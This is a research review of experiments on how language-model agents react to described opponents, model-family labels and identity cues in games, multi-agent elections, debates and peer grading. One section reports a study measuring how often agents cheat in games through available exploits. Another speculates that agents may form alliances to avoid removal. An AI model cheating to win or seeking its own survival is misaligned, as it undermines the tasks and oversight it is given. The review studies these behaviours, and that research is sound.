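| Audiences at game theory conferences | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 0.7 |

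All five models overestimated the students from various faculties, though the two GPT models came within three points of the winning number. Four of the five underestimated the economics students, and three underestimated the conference audiences. Only Llama 4 Maverick overestimated every group. All five guessed lowest against the conference audiences, who had also guessed lowest. But they guessed higher against the economics students than against the students from various faculties, even though the economics students had guessed lower.

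### A description that barely changed cheating

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, studied whether agents cheat, a choice to which the opponent's skill is less obviously relevant. They had five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5-Codex and Qwen3.6 Plus) play three two-player games: Battleship, a blind auction, and a conversation game in which each player tries to make the other say a secret word. The agent had two ways to cheat, and software automatically recorded whether it used them.

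The prompt introduced the opponent as another language model and described it as very weak, very capable or cutting-edge. Each description had three phrasings, and a control version left the description out. The opponent was actually the same model as the agent, and the opponent's prompt never contained a description, so only the agent's information varied. Roth and colleagues ran each combination of model, game and description five to 15 times, and each run was three games in a row.

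For most models, the description changed the cheating rate by less than one standard error, a measure of how much a result typically varies by chance. The cheating rate depended much more on the model and the game. Roth and colleagues don't name or discuss the exceptions in their text. Shifts of more than one standard error are common even without a real effect, so the exceptions are weak evidence that any model took the description into account.

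The agents may have responded to difficulty that they experienced but not to difficulty that they only read about. In single-player puzzles, the same models generally cheated more as the puzzles got harder. A strong opponent should also make a game harder, so describing the opponent as strong could have had an effect. But the description did not make the games harder, because the agent always played against its own model. The models did not ignore prompts in general, since all five cheated less in the puzzles when the prompt forbade it.

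### Why the results differ

A player in the guessing game needs some view of the other players to choose well, whereas cheating can help against any opponent. Suppose cheating guarantees a win, and without it the agent would beat a weak opponent 90% of the time and a strong one 30% of the time. Cheating then adds 10 percentage points to its chance of winning against the weak opponent and 70 against the strong one. An agent with no qualms will cheat against both, and one that refuses on principle will cheat against neither. Describing the opponent as weak or strong therefore changes the behavior only of an agent that would cheat for a large gain but not a small one.

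Some of the five models seem to avoid cheating on principle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never cheated in a broader set of eight two-player games, so describing its opponent as weak could hardly have made it cheat less. The other four used the more common kind of cheating in roughly 27% to 34% of runs, so their rates could have risen or fallen. But an agent also had to discover that it could cheat, and the description of the opponent didn't help with that.

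This explanation is incomplete, because descriptions can also change guesses when the opponent's skill is irrelevant. In the two-player version of the game, 0 never loses, since two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number. Yet all five of Alekseenko and colleagues' models guessed higher against first-year students than against academics at a conference. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 21.7 against the students and 13.9 against the academics. None of the models' answers explained that 0 was the best choice whatever the opponent did. A game about guessing others' guesses may prompt a model to think about its opponent even when it doesn't need to.

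The cheating experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. If a model cheats in 30% of runs, the standard error for one game is about 12 percentage points with 15 runs and 20 points with five. The error bars in Roth and colleagues' chart are averages of these per-game errors, so a description that raised cheating from 30% to 40% could easily look like no effect. Kim measured a much larger shift and had 50 answers for every model and prompt, each on a scale of 0 to 100 rather than a yes or no.

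The two experiments also compared different opponents. Kim's large effect came from describing opponents as humans rather than AIs, while every opponent in the cheating experiment was a language model. Kim's closest comparison, between "other AI models" and "AI models like you", changed guesses by only about a point, although many models were already guessing 0. On this comparison, the two results hardly conflict.

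"Very capable" is also vague about what an opponent will do. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, gave four models much more specific descriptions of the opponent. In one of their games, each player asks for an amount between 50 and 70 and receives it, and the largest bonus goes to a player who asks for exactly 2 less than the opponent. A player who ignores the opponent asks for 70, a player who expects 70 asks for 68, and a player who expects 68 asks for 66, so each depth of reasoning leads to a different answer. Zhang and Sarkar designed or altered their games so that a model couldn't recall a published solution, which is a risk with the guessing game.

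When the prompt conveyed the opponent's depth, every model chose the right reply or one that was a single step away at least 80% of the time in all four games. When the models instead had the least noisy set of 30 past moves by the opponent, they did well in the game above. But they chose exactly the right reply in only 10% to 18% of trials in an auction game and under 3% in a bargaining game. Exact information about an opponent's strategy also helped in *GENSTRAT* (2026), where frontier models took more advantage of programmed opponents when they could read the program.

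Finally, Kim's models had only the description of their opponent, while an agent in the cheating experiment could watch its opponent play over three games and might have discounted a description that didn't match what it saw.

None of these studies used the same descriptions in both tasks. A direct test would have the five models that Roth and colleagues used play the guessing game against AIs described as "very weak" and "cutting-edge". If those models guessed much higher against the weak AIs but still cheated equally against both, that would show that they understood the descriptions but didn't use them when deciding whether to cheat.

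## Cooperation under true, hidden and false model names

An agent can learn from a model name which family its counterpart belongs to, and whether that family is its own. Unlike "very weak" or "cutting-edge", the name doesn't state how strong the counterpart is. In groups of open-weight models, agents side with others that carry the same label, even when the label is false or only a colour, and the group gets less done. In two-player games, a shared name sometimes raises cooperation and sometimes lowers it. This may have more to do with how predictable a similar agent is than with loyalty to one's own kind.

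### Groups that split along their labels

Del Giudice and colleagues tested the family names in two games that all the agents win or lose together. In Leader Election, each agent votes for one agent per round, possibly itself, and sends its vote with a short message to two others. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, the agents vote to remove one member per round, and each removal requires about two-thirds of the votes. The group succeeds if it shrinks to a target size in time. A third task uses GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. The agents discuss a question and elect a leader, whose answer becomes the group's.

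The agents came from up to five open-weight families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. With true labels, the prompt told each agent its own family and every other agent's. With false labels, the prompt gave the wrong family for every agent, both to the agent itself and to the others. Without labels, the prompt identified agents only by handles such as "agent_3".

To test whether a group had split, Del Giudice and colleagues measured how often one agent's vote was followed by a matching vote from an agent it had contacted. If agent 1 sends its vote to agent 4 in five rounds, and agent 4 votes the same way in the next round three times, the link from 1 to 4 has a weight of 3/5. They then ran two checks. First, they compared the average weight of links between agents with the same label to that of links between agents with different labels. Second, they used an algorithm to sort the agents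 into communities that tended to agree, without using the labels, and scored how well the communities matched the labels, where about 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match. They use the term "factionalism" only when a set of runs passes both checks.

| Labels the agents saw | Communities compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
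| True family names | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| False family names | Announced families | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| False family names | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |
| Colours shuffled across families | Colours | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

Each range covers six combinations of group size and family balance, with 50 runs of each. All the labelled groups split and none of the unlabelled ones did. With false names, the groups split along the announced families, and the match with the true families was mostly close to chance. The match was clearly higher only in groups of nine with families of unequal size, where giving every agent a false name meant putting all the members of one true family under the same label.

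The groups also split along colours, so the reputations of the model names can't fully explain the splits. In Exclusion, colours split the groups more sharply than family names did. The results held when the researchers replaced Gemma with another model, although the splits were weaker, and when they gave all the models the same sampling settings.

The agents mostly accepted their false names. When asked which model family they belonged to, they gave the false name in 78% of answers and the true one in 11%. Agents with no label named their own family only 35% of the time. In one election with false labels, a Qwen model labelled as GPT wrote that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence".

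### Separating style from the label

Models from one family also write alike, so agents might have sided with those whose writing was familiar. To test this, Del Giudice and colleagues calculated the probability that the other agents' models assigned to each agent's messages. Models usually assign higher probability to text that resembles their own. Messages from the same true family scored slightly higher, by at most 0.07 natural-log units per character. But this gap also appeared without labels, when the groups didn't split, and under false labels it still followed the true family. The agents therefore had a stylistic cue throughout but did not organise themselves around it.

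To measure the effect of the labels, the researchers calculated the probability that an agent's model assigned to each peer's vote as its own next vote, given everything the agent had read up to that point. Votes by agents of the same family had a clear advantage with labels and almost none without them. When the labels were false, the advantage went to agents with the same announced family.

Agents choose whom to write to, so those with the same label may write to each other more and see each other's votes more often. That alone could raise the probability in this second probe, so the probe doesn't show that agents find a message more persuasive when it comes from their own side. More frequent contact could also explain stronger links within a label, because the within-label and between-label averages count a pair that never made contact as zero. The models also differed. In Exclusion with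 true labels, GPT-OSS gave no advantage to votes from its own family, though it did favour its announced family when the labels were false.

### What the labels cost

| Task | Agents | Success, no labels | Success, false labels | Success, true labels | Tokens per run, no labels | Tokens per run, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 91,000 | 161,000 |
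| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 96% | 86% | 114,000 | 208,000 |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 85% | 84% | 216,000 | 403,000 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 95% | 89% | 166,000 | 227,000 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 58% | 50% | 219,000 | 295,000 |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 623,000 | 711,000 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 82% | 72% | 75% | 316,000 | 346,000 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 12 | 72% | 62% | 64% | 395,000 | 430,000 |

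Labels lowered the success rate in every row. True labels cut average success in the two games from 96% to 81%, leaving out the 25-agent version of Exclusion, which was nearly impossible with or without labels. On GPQA-Diamond, a group fails if its leader is wrong or if nobody wins the election, so the drop there isn't purely a loss of accuracy.

This is probably because both games need a large majority to agree on one name, and nothing about the task favours any particular name. If three families of three each back their own candidate, each candidate gets three votes, short of the seven needed. Without labels, the agents have no obvious way to divide into groups.

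Del Giudice and colleagues designed the games so that no agent gains by supporting its own family, but an agent could interpret the prompts differently. In the election prompt, the leader is the group's only direct channel to humans, and will speak for the other agents and pass on orders. Under the Exclusion prompt, whoever the group removes "stops participating". An agent seeking influence or survival might therefore look for allies and use the labels to find them. Even if the splits were partly strategic in this way, hiding the labels prevented them.

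However, masking has to remove any tag that agents share. Individual handles caused no splits, but replacing "Qwen" and "Gemma" with neutral codes for the two makers would probably produce the same splits as the colours did.

### Playing against "yourself"

Fewer players make it easier to see what a shared name does to an individual agent. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a repeated public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, both players receive 10 points and choose how many to put in a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and the players split it equally:

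payoff = (10 − own contribution) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / 2

Each player therefore receives 0.8 points for every point either player contributes. If both contribute everything, each earns 16. If neither contributes, each earns 10. If one contributes everything and the other contributes nothing, the contributor earns 8 and the other earns 18.

Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B. In the "no-name" condition, the prompt described the opponent as another AI agent. In the "name" condition, it falsely gave the opponent the player's own model name, so GPT-4o read that it was playing GPT-4o. The prompt also set the player's goal. A "collective" player had to put collective welfare first, a "selfish" player had to maximise its own payoff, and a "neutral" player got only the rules. Each combination of goals ran for 100 games per condition.

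The researchers then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts, without asking for the model's reasoning or reminding it every round whom it was playing. The table shows how much the name changed the average contribution, in points out of 10, when both players had the same goal.

| Model | Collective, first version | Neutral, first version | Selfish, first version | Collective, reworded | Neutral, reworded | Selfish, reworded |
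|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +0.51 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.18 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.19 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.17 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | +0.11 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.40 | −0.63 |

In the first version, the name made collective players less generous and selfish players more generous. Long and Teplica suspect that the models took the name as information about the opponent's abilities, since some wrote that both players could reason equally well. A collective player might then have been less generous in case its opponent was clever enough to take advantage of it.

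The increase among selfish players may come from a mistake in the prompts. In the paper's main text, the prompt for named selfish players includes an instruction to maximise their own payoff, but the full prompt in the appendix leaves it out. If the appendix is accurate, the "selfish" players in the name condition were not told to be selfish, which would explain why they gave more. The reworded prompts include the instruction in both conditions, and the large increase disappears.

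The drop among collective players has no such explanation, but it also shrank. Across all nine combinations of goals, the reworded name changed contributions by less than one point in 34 of 36 cases. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually gave a little less when they saw their own names. The reminders may have caused part of the larger effect in the first version. Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally treated them as suspicious, referring in one game to "the SEVENTH reminder".

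The models also may not have known that the name was theirs. The two-player prompts included the opponent's name but not the player's own. In one response, Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the name "Claude Sonnet 4" and concluded only that it was playing another AI. No condition used a different model's name, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing one's own name from the effect of seeing any name.

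A third experiment fixed some of these problems. Four real copies of a model played each other, and the prompt in the name condition made their relationship clearer by describing the opponents as "three other" copies of the named model. Collective players gave more when they saw the name, by up to about 2.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for Llama 4 Maverick. Selfish Qwen3 gave up to 2.5 points more, and selfish Llama 4 gave less. The name made no significant difference to GPT-4o. Because the effect on collective players reversed between the first experiment and the third, these results don't support a general rule that models cooperate more, or less, with themselves.

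### Why a copy can be worth cooperating with

A model could cooperate with a copy of itself without caring about it. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) covers more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. On this account, a shared name matters only because it suggests that the other player will reason the same way and reach the same decision.

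A one-round prisoner's dilemma shows why that could be a reason to cooperate. Suppose both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the other player cooperates if I do, and q the chance that it cooperates if I defect. On average, then:

- cooperating earns 2p
- defecting earns 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q

Cooperating earns more than defecting if p − q is more than one half. If the other player's choice is unrelated to mine, p equals q and defecting earns 1 more, whether the other player is generous or ruthless. If the other player is an exact copy that always does what I do, p is 1 and q is 0, so cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1.

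Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because a player's choice is evidence of what a similar player will choose. Causal decision theorists reject it because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. A causal reasoner would defect even against a perfect copy, as long as the two decide separately.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how similar another player must be for a model to cooperate. They told nine models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and had them play a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

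The formula predicts roughly that range, depending on what a model assumes about a player that doesn't copy it. Most often, the models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. A score of s then gives p = s and q = 0, so cooperating is the better choice when s is above 50%. In a few responses, a model assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite. Then q is 1 − s, and the threshold rises to 75%.

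| Similarity score | Cooperate, either assumption | Defect, if the other otherwise defects | Defect, if the other otherwise does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In their written reasoning, the models mostly discussed their own payoff and rarely the welfare of both players, which fits this account. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned causally and defected at every similarity score. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits neither theory. Its cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the similarity score was 80%, then fell as similarity rose further.

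But many models also cooperated when the score gave them no good reason to. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but described it as unavailable. In another test, Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini and Claude responded to it as if it were meaningful. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised it as noise, but when the score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. The models seem to respond to "similar" partly as a friendly word and partly as evidence about what the other player will do.

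Models also overestimate how similar they are to each other. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge, their answers agreed so rarely that similarity scores based on agreement led to almost no cooperation. When each model instead read the other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity itself, the scores were much higher, and the players recovered about 62% of the possible gain from cooperating, up from 2%. Cooperation based on a mistaken belief in similarity is easy to exploit. A seller could earn the highest payoff in the game by persuading a buyer that the two reasoned alike and then defecting.

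The correlation account explains less of Long and Teplica's results. In their two-player game, a contributed point returns 0.8 to the player that gives it, so a selfish player comes out ahead if its opponent matches more than a quarter of any extra contribution. Selfish models that thought they were facing a copy should therefore have given much more, but with the reworded prompts they didn't. With four copies, each opponent would have to match more than half, and only Qwen3 clearly gave more. A collective player shouldn't need the correlation, because every point it contributes adds 0.6 to the total. Perhaps the models didn't recognise themselves, or perhaps after the first few rounds the opponent's contributions mattered more than its name.

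### Group labels against individual records

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) suggests that agents side with strangers of the same colour because of what they have seen their group do. Neither correlation nor reputation explains this behaviour. Chen placed eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made separate decisions in which Chen varied what it knew. Chen ran the main experiments on 15 OpenAI models and repeated the most important experiments on three Claude models.

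In the free version of Chen's design, which earlier studies of this kind had used, the agent must give away all ten points. In the costly version, it can keep them. The table shows favouritism in points out of ten. The last column is for an artificial history in which groups generally favoured their own members, but the insider had been stingy to the agent and the outsider generous. In that column, a positive number means the agent sided with its group, and a negative number means it went by the individual's record.

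| Model | Label alone, giving is free | Label alone, giving is costly | Added by ten rounds of history, giving is costly | Stingy insider against generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 | +4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.55 | 4.76 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 | −0.24 |
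| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 | −4.02 |

When giving was free, most models heavily favoured their group on the basis of a label alone. When they could keep the points, the label's median effect among models that showed a large one fell from about 6 points to about 2. History then had more influence than the label, and agents that had seen their group favour itself also favoured newcomers with the group's label. These were points in a game, so the results could differ with real money.

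Agents copied the behaviour they had observed. When Chen wrote histories in which everyone split points equally, favouritism nearly vanished. When the agent's own group had favoured the other group, all 15 OpenAI models did the same, which a fixed loyalty to their own label would not produce.

An agent's individual record could also outweigh its group membership. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models preferred a generous outsider to a stingy insider, while the four smallest preferred the stingy insider. Showing the labels again when the models made their decision shifted some mid-sized models back towards their group. GPT-4.1 went from favouring the outsider by 1.6 points to favouring the insider by 0.5. A visible label can therefore make an agent give less weight to a record it has already seen.

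These results suggest why the factions in Leader Election lasted. Voters give up nothing directly by voting, as in Chen's free version, so a label has a large influence at the start. Each round of voting for one's own side then adds to the history that agents copy. This explanation remains a guess because the two studies used different models and games. The newest models may also behave differently. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 split their points equally in nearly every live game, and a group of such models might never begin voting by faction. But after an artificial history of groups favouring themselves, Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points, while Opus 5.5 did so by only 0.8.

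Favouritism of this kind is easy to miss for someone who counts only the types of action in the logs, without checking who received them. Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, ran groups of 20 agents for 500 turns with six small open-weight models. On each turn, an agent met a random partner and chose an action, such as complimenting, cooperating with or criticising it. The agents showed no bias when group labels were hidden. When the labels were visible, all six models favoured their own group with compliments and cooperation and stayed neutral towards the other, but they did not criticise or gossip more. Qwen3's share of neutral turns was 30 percentage points higher with outsiders.

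### What a shared name reveals about strength

These labels all indicate a family, a group or a degree of similarity, not how capable a counterpart is, and the experiments give little evidence about whether agents cooperate differently with counterparts they think are strong. The colours and arbitrary group names changed behaviour even though they carried no information about skill. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player's skill affects whether cooperation is worthwhile only if it changes p or q, which together describe how closely that player's choice follows one's own.

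Agents can still use a name to estimate capability. An agent that recognises its own model's name learns that its counterpart is about as strong as itself. Players in Long and Teplica's experiment sometimes mentioned this, but the experiment included no names of stronger or weaker models for comparison. If agents in the mixed groups had treated family names as a ranking of skill, they should have tended to agree on the best family and elect one of its members. Instead, they backed members of their own families, including on GPQA-Diamond, where choosing a skilled leader would have helped.

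An agent can also rate its own family too highly. In one group of nine with true labels, a Qwen agent had the right answer to an astronomy question but voted for a leader with a wrong answer, another Qwen agent, writing that "Qwen models are usually reliable". One round later, it switched to the wrong answer after two Qwen agents sent messages supporting it. The label may not have been the only reason, since the agent had also read their arguments, but in its reasoning it again described both as smart because they were Qwen models. The agent it had voted for became leader with seven of the nine votes, and the group got the question wrong.

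## Removing names from debates and peer scoring

The Qwen agent that trusted other Qwen agents on the astronomy question could do so only because its prompt named their family. Hiding names is a simple remedy that requires only a small change to the prompt and no retraining. Three studies compared the same agents with identities shown and hidden, one in debates over questions with known answers, one in panels that score political statements, and one in a system where models grade each other's work. Hiding identities greatly reduced deference in the debates but barely changed their accuracy. Its effect on the panels was too small to tell from noise, and its effect on the grades varied by model.

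### Hiding which answer is the agent's own

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again, then settle the group's answer by majority vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, ran debates between five copies of the same model, in which each copy read one other copy's previous answer. They masked whether an answer was the agent's own or its peer's; there were no model names to hide.

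Conformity is the share of disagreements between an agent and its peer in which the agent switched to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it kept its own. The two can add up to less than 100% because an agent sometimes switches to a third answer.

More conformity than obstinacy doesn't prove bias, since an agent that was unsure of its answer has a good reason to switch. Choi, Zhu and Li therefore model an agent's beliefs as a weight on each possible answer, where the chance of giving an answer is its share of the total weight. After reading both answers, the agent adds an amount w(self) to its own answer and w(peer) to its peer's. This gives:

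conformity − obstinacy = [(old weight on peer's answer − old weight on own answer) + (w(peer) − w(self))] / new total weight

The first difference reflects what the agent already believed, and the second reflects whose answer it was. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 on its own answer, 2 on its peer's and 1 on everything else (invented figures). If it adds 1 to its own answer and 3 to its peer's, the weights become 4, 5 and 1. It will switch to its peer's answer 50% of the time and keep its own 40%, even though it began by favouring its own. If it can't tell whose answer is whose and adds 2 to each, the weights become 5, 4 and 1, and it will switch 40% of the time and keep its own answer 50%.

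The identity bias coefficient is the gap between conformity and obstinacy with labels, minus the same gap without them. In the example, it is 0.1 − (−0.1), or 0.2. A positive coefficient means the labels made the agent more deferential, and a negative one means they made it more stubborn.

The standard prompt presented one answer as the agent's "most recent opinion" and the other as another agent's. The masked prompt listed both as opinions from agents, in random order. The table shows the coefficient for each model on science questions (GPQA), medical exam questions, sentence completion (HellaSwag) and school maths problems (GSM8K).

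| Model | Science | Medicine | Sentence completion | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.098 | 0.307 | 0.252 | 0.080 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.087 | −0.015 | 0.100 | −0.145 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.331 | 0.408 | 0.539 | 0.220 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.262 | 0.584 | 0.311 | 0.092 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.079 |

Labels made agents defer more to their peers in 18 of 20 cases. The effect was largest for Qwen2.5 32B on medicine. When it disagreed with its peer, it switched 80% of the time and kept its own answer 19% of the time with labels, compared with 51% and 49% without them. The clearest exception was Mistral, which kept its own answer more often on school maths when labels showed which answer was its own.

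The smaller coefficients may be due to chance. Without labels, two answers by copies of the same model are interchangeable, so an agent has no way to favour its own and the gap should average zero. The measured gap was typically about 0.06 in either direction, and it reached 0.16 in two cases. A coefficient of 0.1 is therefore weak evidence of bias, but most of the Qwen figures are far too large to attribute to chance.

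The coefficient may also include effects of the prompt unrelated to identity. The standard prompt always put the peer's answer second, while the masked prompt shuffled the order. Both prompts then told the agent to "consider these agents' opinions" and update its response. In the standard prompt, that instruction came right after the peer's answer, under a heading for other agents' opinions, so an agent could reasonably have read it as a request to take its peer's view into account. A prompt with labels, shuffled order and neutral instructions would show how much of the deference remains.

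The bias grew in the second round of debate. It shrank when the copies had different personas, such as a doctor or a programmer, falling from 0.584 to 0.390 for Qwen2.5 32B on medicine. Choi, Zhu and Li write in their main text that more peers can compound the bias, but in their appendix the coefficient for Qwen2.5 7B was lower with four disagreeing peers than with one.

### Less deference, about the same accuracy

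Deferring to a peer does harm when an agent gives up a right answer for a wrong one, and helps when it swaps a wrong answer for a right one. Masking names reduced both kinds of switch, but usually reduced the harmful ones by more. For Qwen2.5 32B on medicine, the rate of harmful switches fell by 64% and the rate of helpful ones by 15%.

Even so, accuracy was largely unchanged in both Qwen models and GPT-OSS 20B, the three models for which Choi, Zhu and Li report it. This is compatible with the switching rates because they cover only cases where one agent was right and its peer wrong, and a majority vote often comes out the same after one or two members change their minds.

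They also give a theoretical reason not to expect a gain from masking. Suppose every agent is right 70% of the time on some question. On average, 70% of the weight that an agent adds after a round goes to the right answer, however it divides that weight between itself and its peer. Its expected belief after the debate is therefore the same as before, which makes the belief a martingale. Masking changes how the agent divides the weight but adds no evidence.

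The proof assumes that all the agents draw their answers from the same beliefs, so it doesn't apply to a debate between a strong model and a weak one, where giving more weight to the strong one would raise accuracy. It also treats each answer as only a vote, while real agents read arguments and may find the correct ones more convincing.

Removing the labels can also make answers worse. Choi, Zhu and Li examined five cases in which a Llama agent kept a correct answer with labels but lost it without them. In four, the agent without labels gave all the responses equal weight and was talked into a wrong answer. In the fifth, it reasoned at such length that it never stated an answer. They chose these cases because masking had gone wrong, so the cases don't show how often masking goes wrong.

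Debate adds little accuracy, so masking has little to affect. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compares debate with a majority vote that uses the same amount of computing. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and the difference for Llama 3.1 8B was inconclusive. In all three models, debating agents agreed unanimously on a wrong answer 3 to 7 percentage points more often than agents that reconsidered their answers alone. This matters to anyone who treats unanimity as a sign that an answer is reliable. Masking might reduce these unanimous errors by making agents less deferential, even if average accuracy stays the same, but none of these experiments tested that.

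Agents in the same study gave different weight to otherwise identical messages depending on the source. Reading what an agent writes may not reveal this. Between 49% and 65% of the changes caused by debate could be predicted from the model's internal state before it wrote any reasoning, compared with 13% to 35% when an agent reconsidered alone.

### Masking one channel or both

A system with several parts can reveal an agent's identity in more than one place. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) studied TRUST, a system that rates political statements. A fact-checking model first sends background information to three "advocates". One reads the statement critically, one neutrally and one charitably. Each advocate scores the statement from −2 to +2 on the quality of its argument, its respect for others and its emotional appeal. If the scores differ enough, the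 advocates see each other's scores and reasoning and may revise their own.

The advocates could see model names on the fact-checker's report and on their peers' scores. Dietrich ran the system on 30 statements, five times each, with four panels. Three panels used a single model for all the advocates, and the fourth mixed Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Dietrich hid only the peers' names in one experiment and also hid the fact-checker's name in the other. Each experiment had its own comparison runs with every name visible.

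Dietrich adapted the identity bias coefficient to scores. The size of an advocate's move counts as positive if it is towards the average of its peers' first scores and negative if it is away from it. For example, GPT-5.2 gave a statement 0 for argument, saw a −1 from Gemini and a 0 from Claude, and lowered its own score to −1, which counts as +1. The effect of names is the average of these values with names visible minus the average with names hidden, so a positive effect means names made advocates follow their peers more.

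| Panel | Effect of peers' names | Effect of peers' and fact-checker's names | Average move, all names visible, first experiment | Same condition, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | −0.009 | +0.030 | 0.220 | 0.239 |
| All Gemini | −0.018 | +0.037 | 0.407 | 0.469 |
| All GPT | +0.003 | +0.087 | 0.644 | 0.653 |
| Mixed | +0.003 | −0.031 | 0.354 | 0.391 |

Hiding only the peers' names made almost no difference. When both kinds of name were hidden, advocates in the single-model panels followed their peers a little less, and those in the mixed panel a little more. Dietrich concludes that the two kinds of name have opposite effects that cancel out, so hiding only one kind masks a real bias.

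The design doesn't support that explanation. When Dietrich hid only the peers' names, the fact-checker's name was visible on both sides of the comparison, so its effect could not have cancelled anything. Two opposite effects would cancel when both names are hidden, because that comparison measures their sum. If hiding only the peers' names changes nothing but hiding both names does, there are two simpler explanations. Perhaps only the fact-checker's name mattered, or perhaps either name was enough to set off the same reaction, so hiding one made no difference while the other was visible. The second possibility is a good reason to mask every channel when testing for bias.

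There may also have been no effect to explain. The last two columns of the table come from identical conditions, so they should match, but they differ by up to 0.062. Comparing the fully masked runs with the first experiment's visible runs instead of the second's changes the Gemini panel's effect from +0.037 to −0.025. Only the GPT panel's effect stays about the same size, at +0.078. Dietrich acknowledges that none of the effects reaches two standard errors and calls them directional estimates.

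Dietrich also recommends mixed panels as more robust, partly because they reached agreement in 61% of second rounds, compared with 30% to 45% for single-model panels. But members of the all-Claude panel followed their peers less than members of the mixed panel did, whether or not names were visible. Agreement also isn't necessarily desirable in a system that relies on its advocates to disagree.

### Grading with and without names

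In *PeerRank* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 commercial models each wrote 35 exam questions, answered all 420 and graded every answer from 1 to 10. They graded the answers once with names visible and once with names hidden, in shuffled order both times. A third round hid the names but kept the order fixed. A model's name effect is its average score from the other 11 models with names visible, minus that average with names hidden.

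In the first version of their paper, Margalit and colleagues report that more recognisable models scored higher when judges could see their names. They plot the effect for each model but give no figures in the text, and they don't define what makes a name recognisable. In a later version, they say that names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. An answer shown first also scored 0.39 points higher on average. Since the top two models were nearly tied, even a small name effect could have changed which ranked first.

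A famous name doesn't always help a text. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge their own and each other's texts with no names, true names and false names. Claude's preference score for its own text rose from 47% with no name to 60% with its real name, while ChatGPT's score for its own fell from 50% to 45%. Text by Claude dropped from 60% under its real name to 18% under the name "Gemini". Gemini is also well known, so judges seem to respond to what they associate with a name rather than to how well they know it.

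Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale at the University of Zurich found a similar pattern across 192,000 assessments of texts on controversial topics. The four models they tested showed systematic bias only when the researchers attributed a text to a person of a particular nationality or to another language model.

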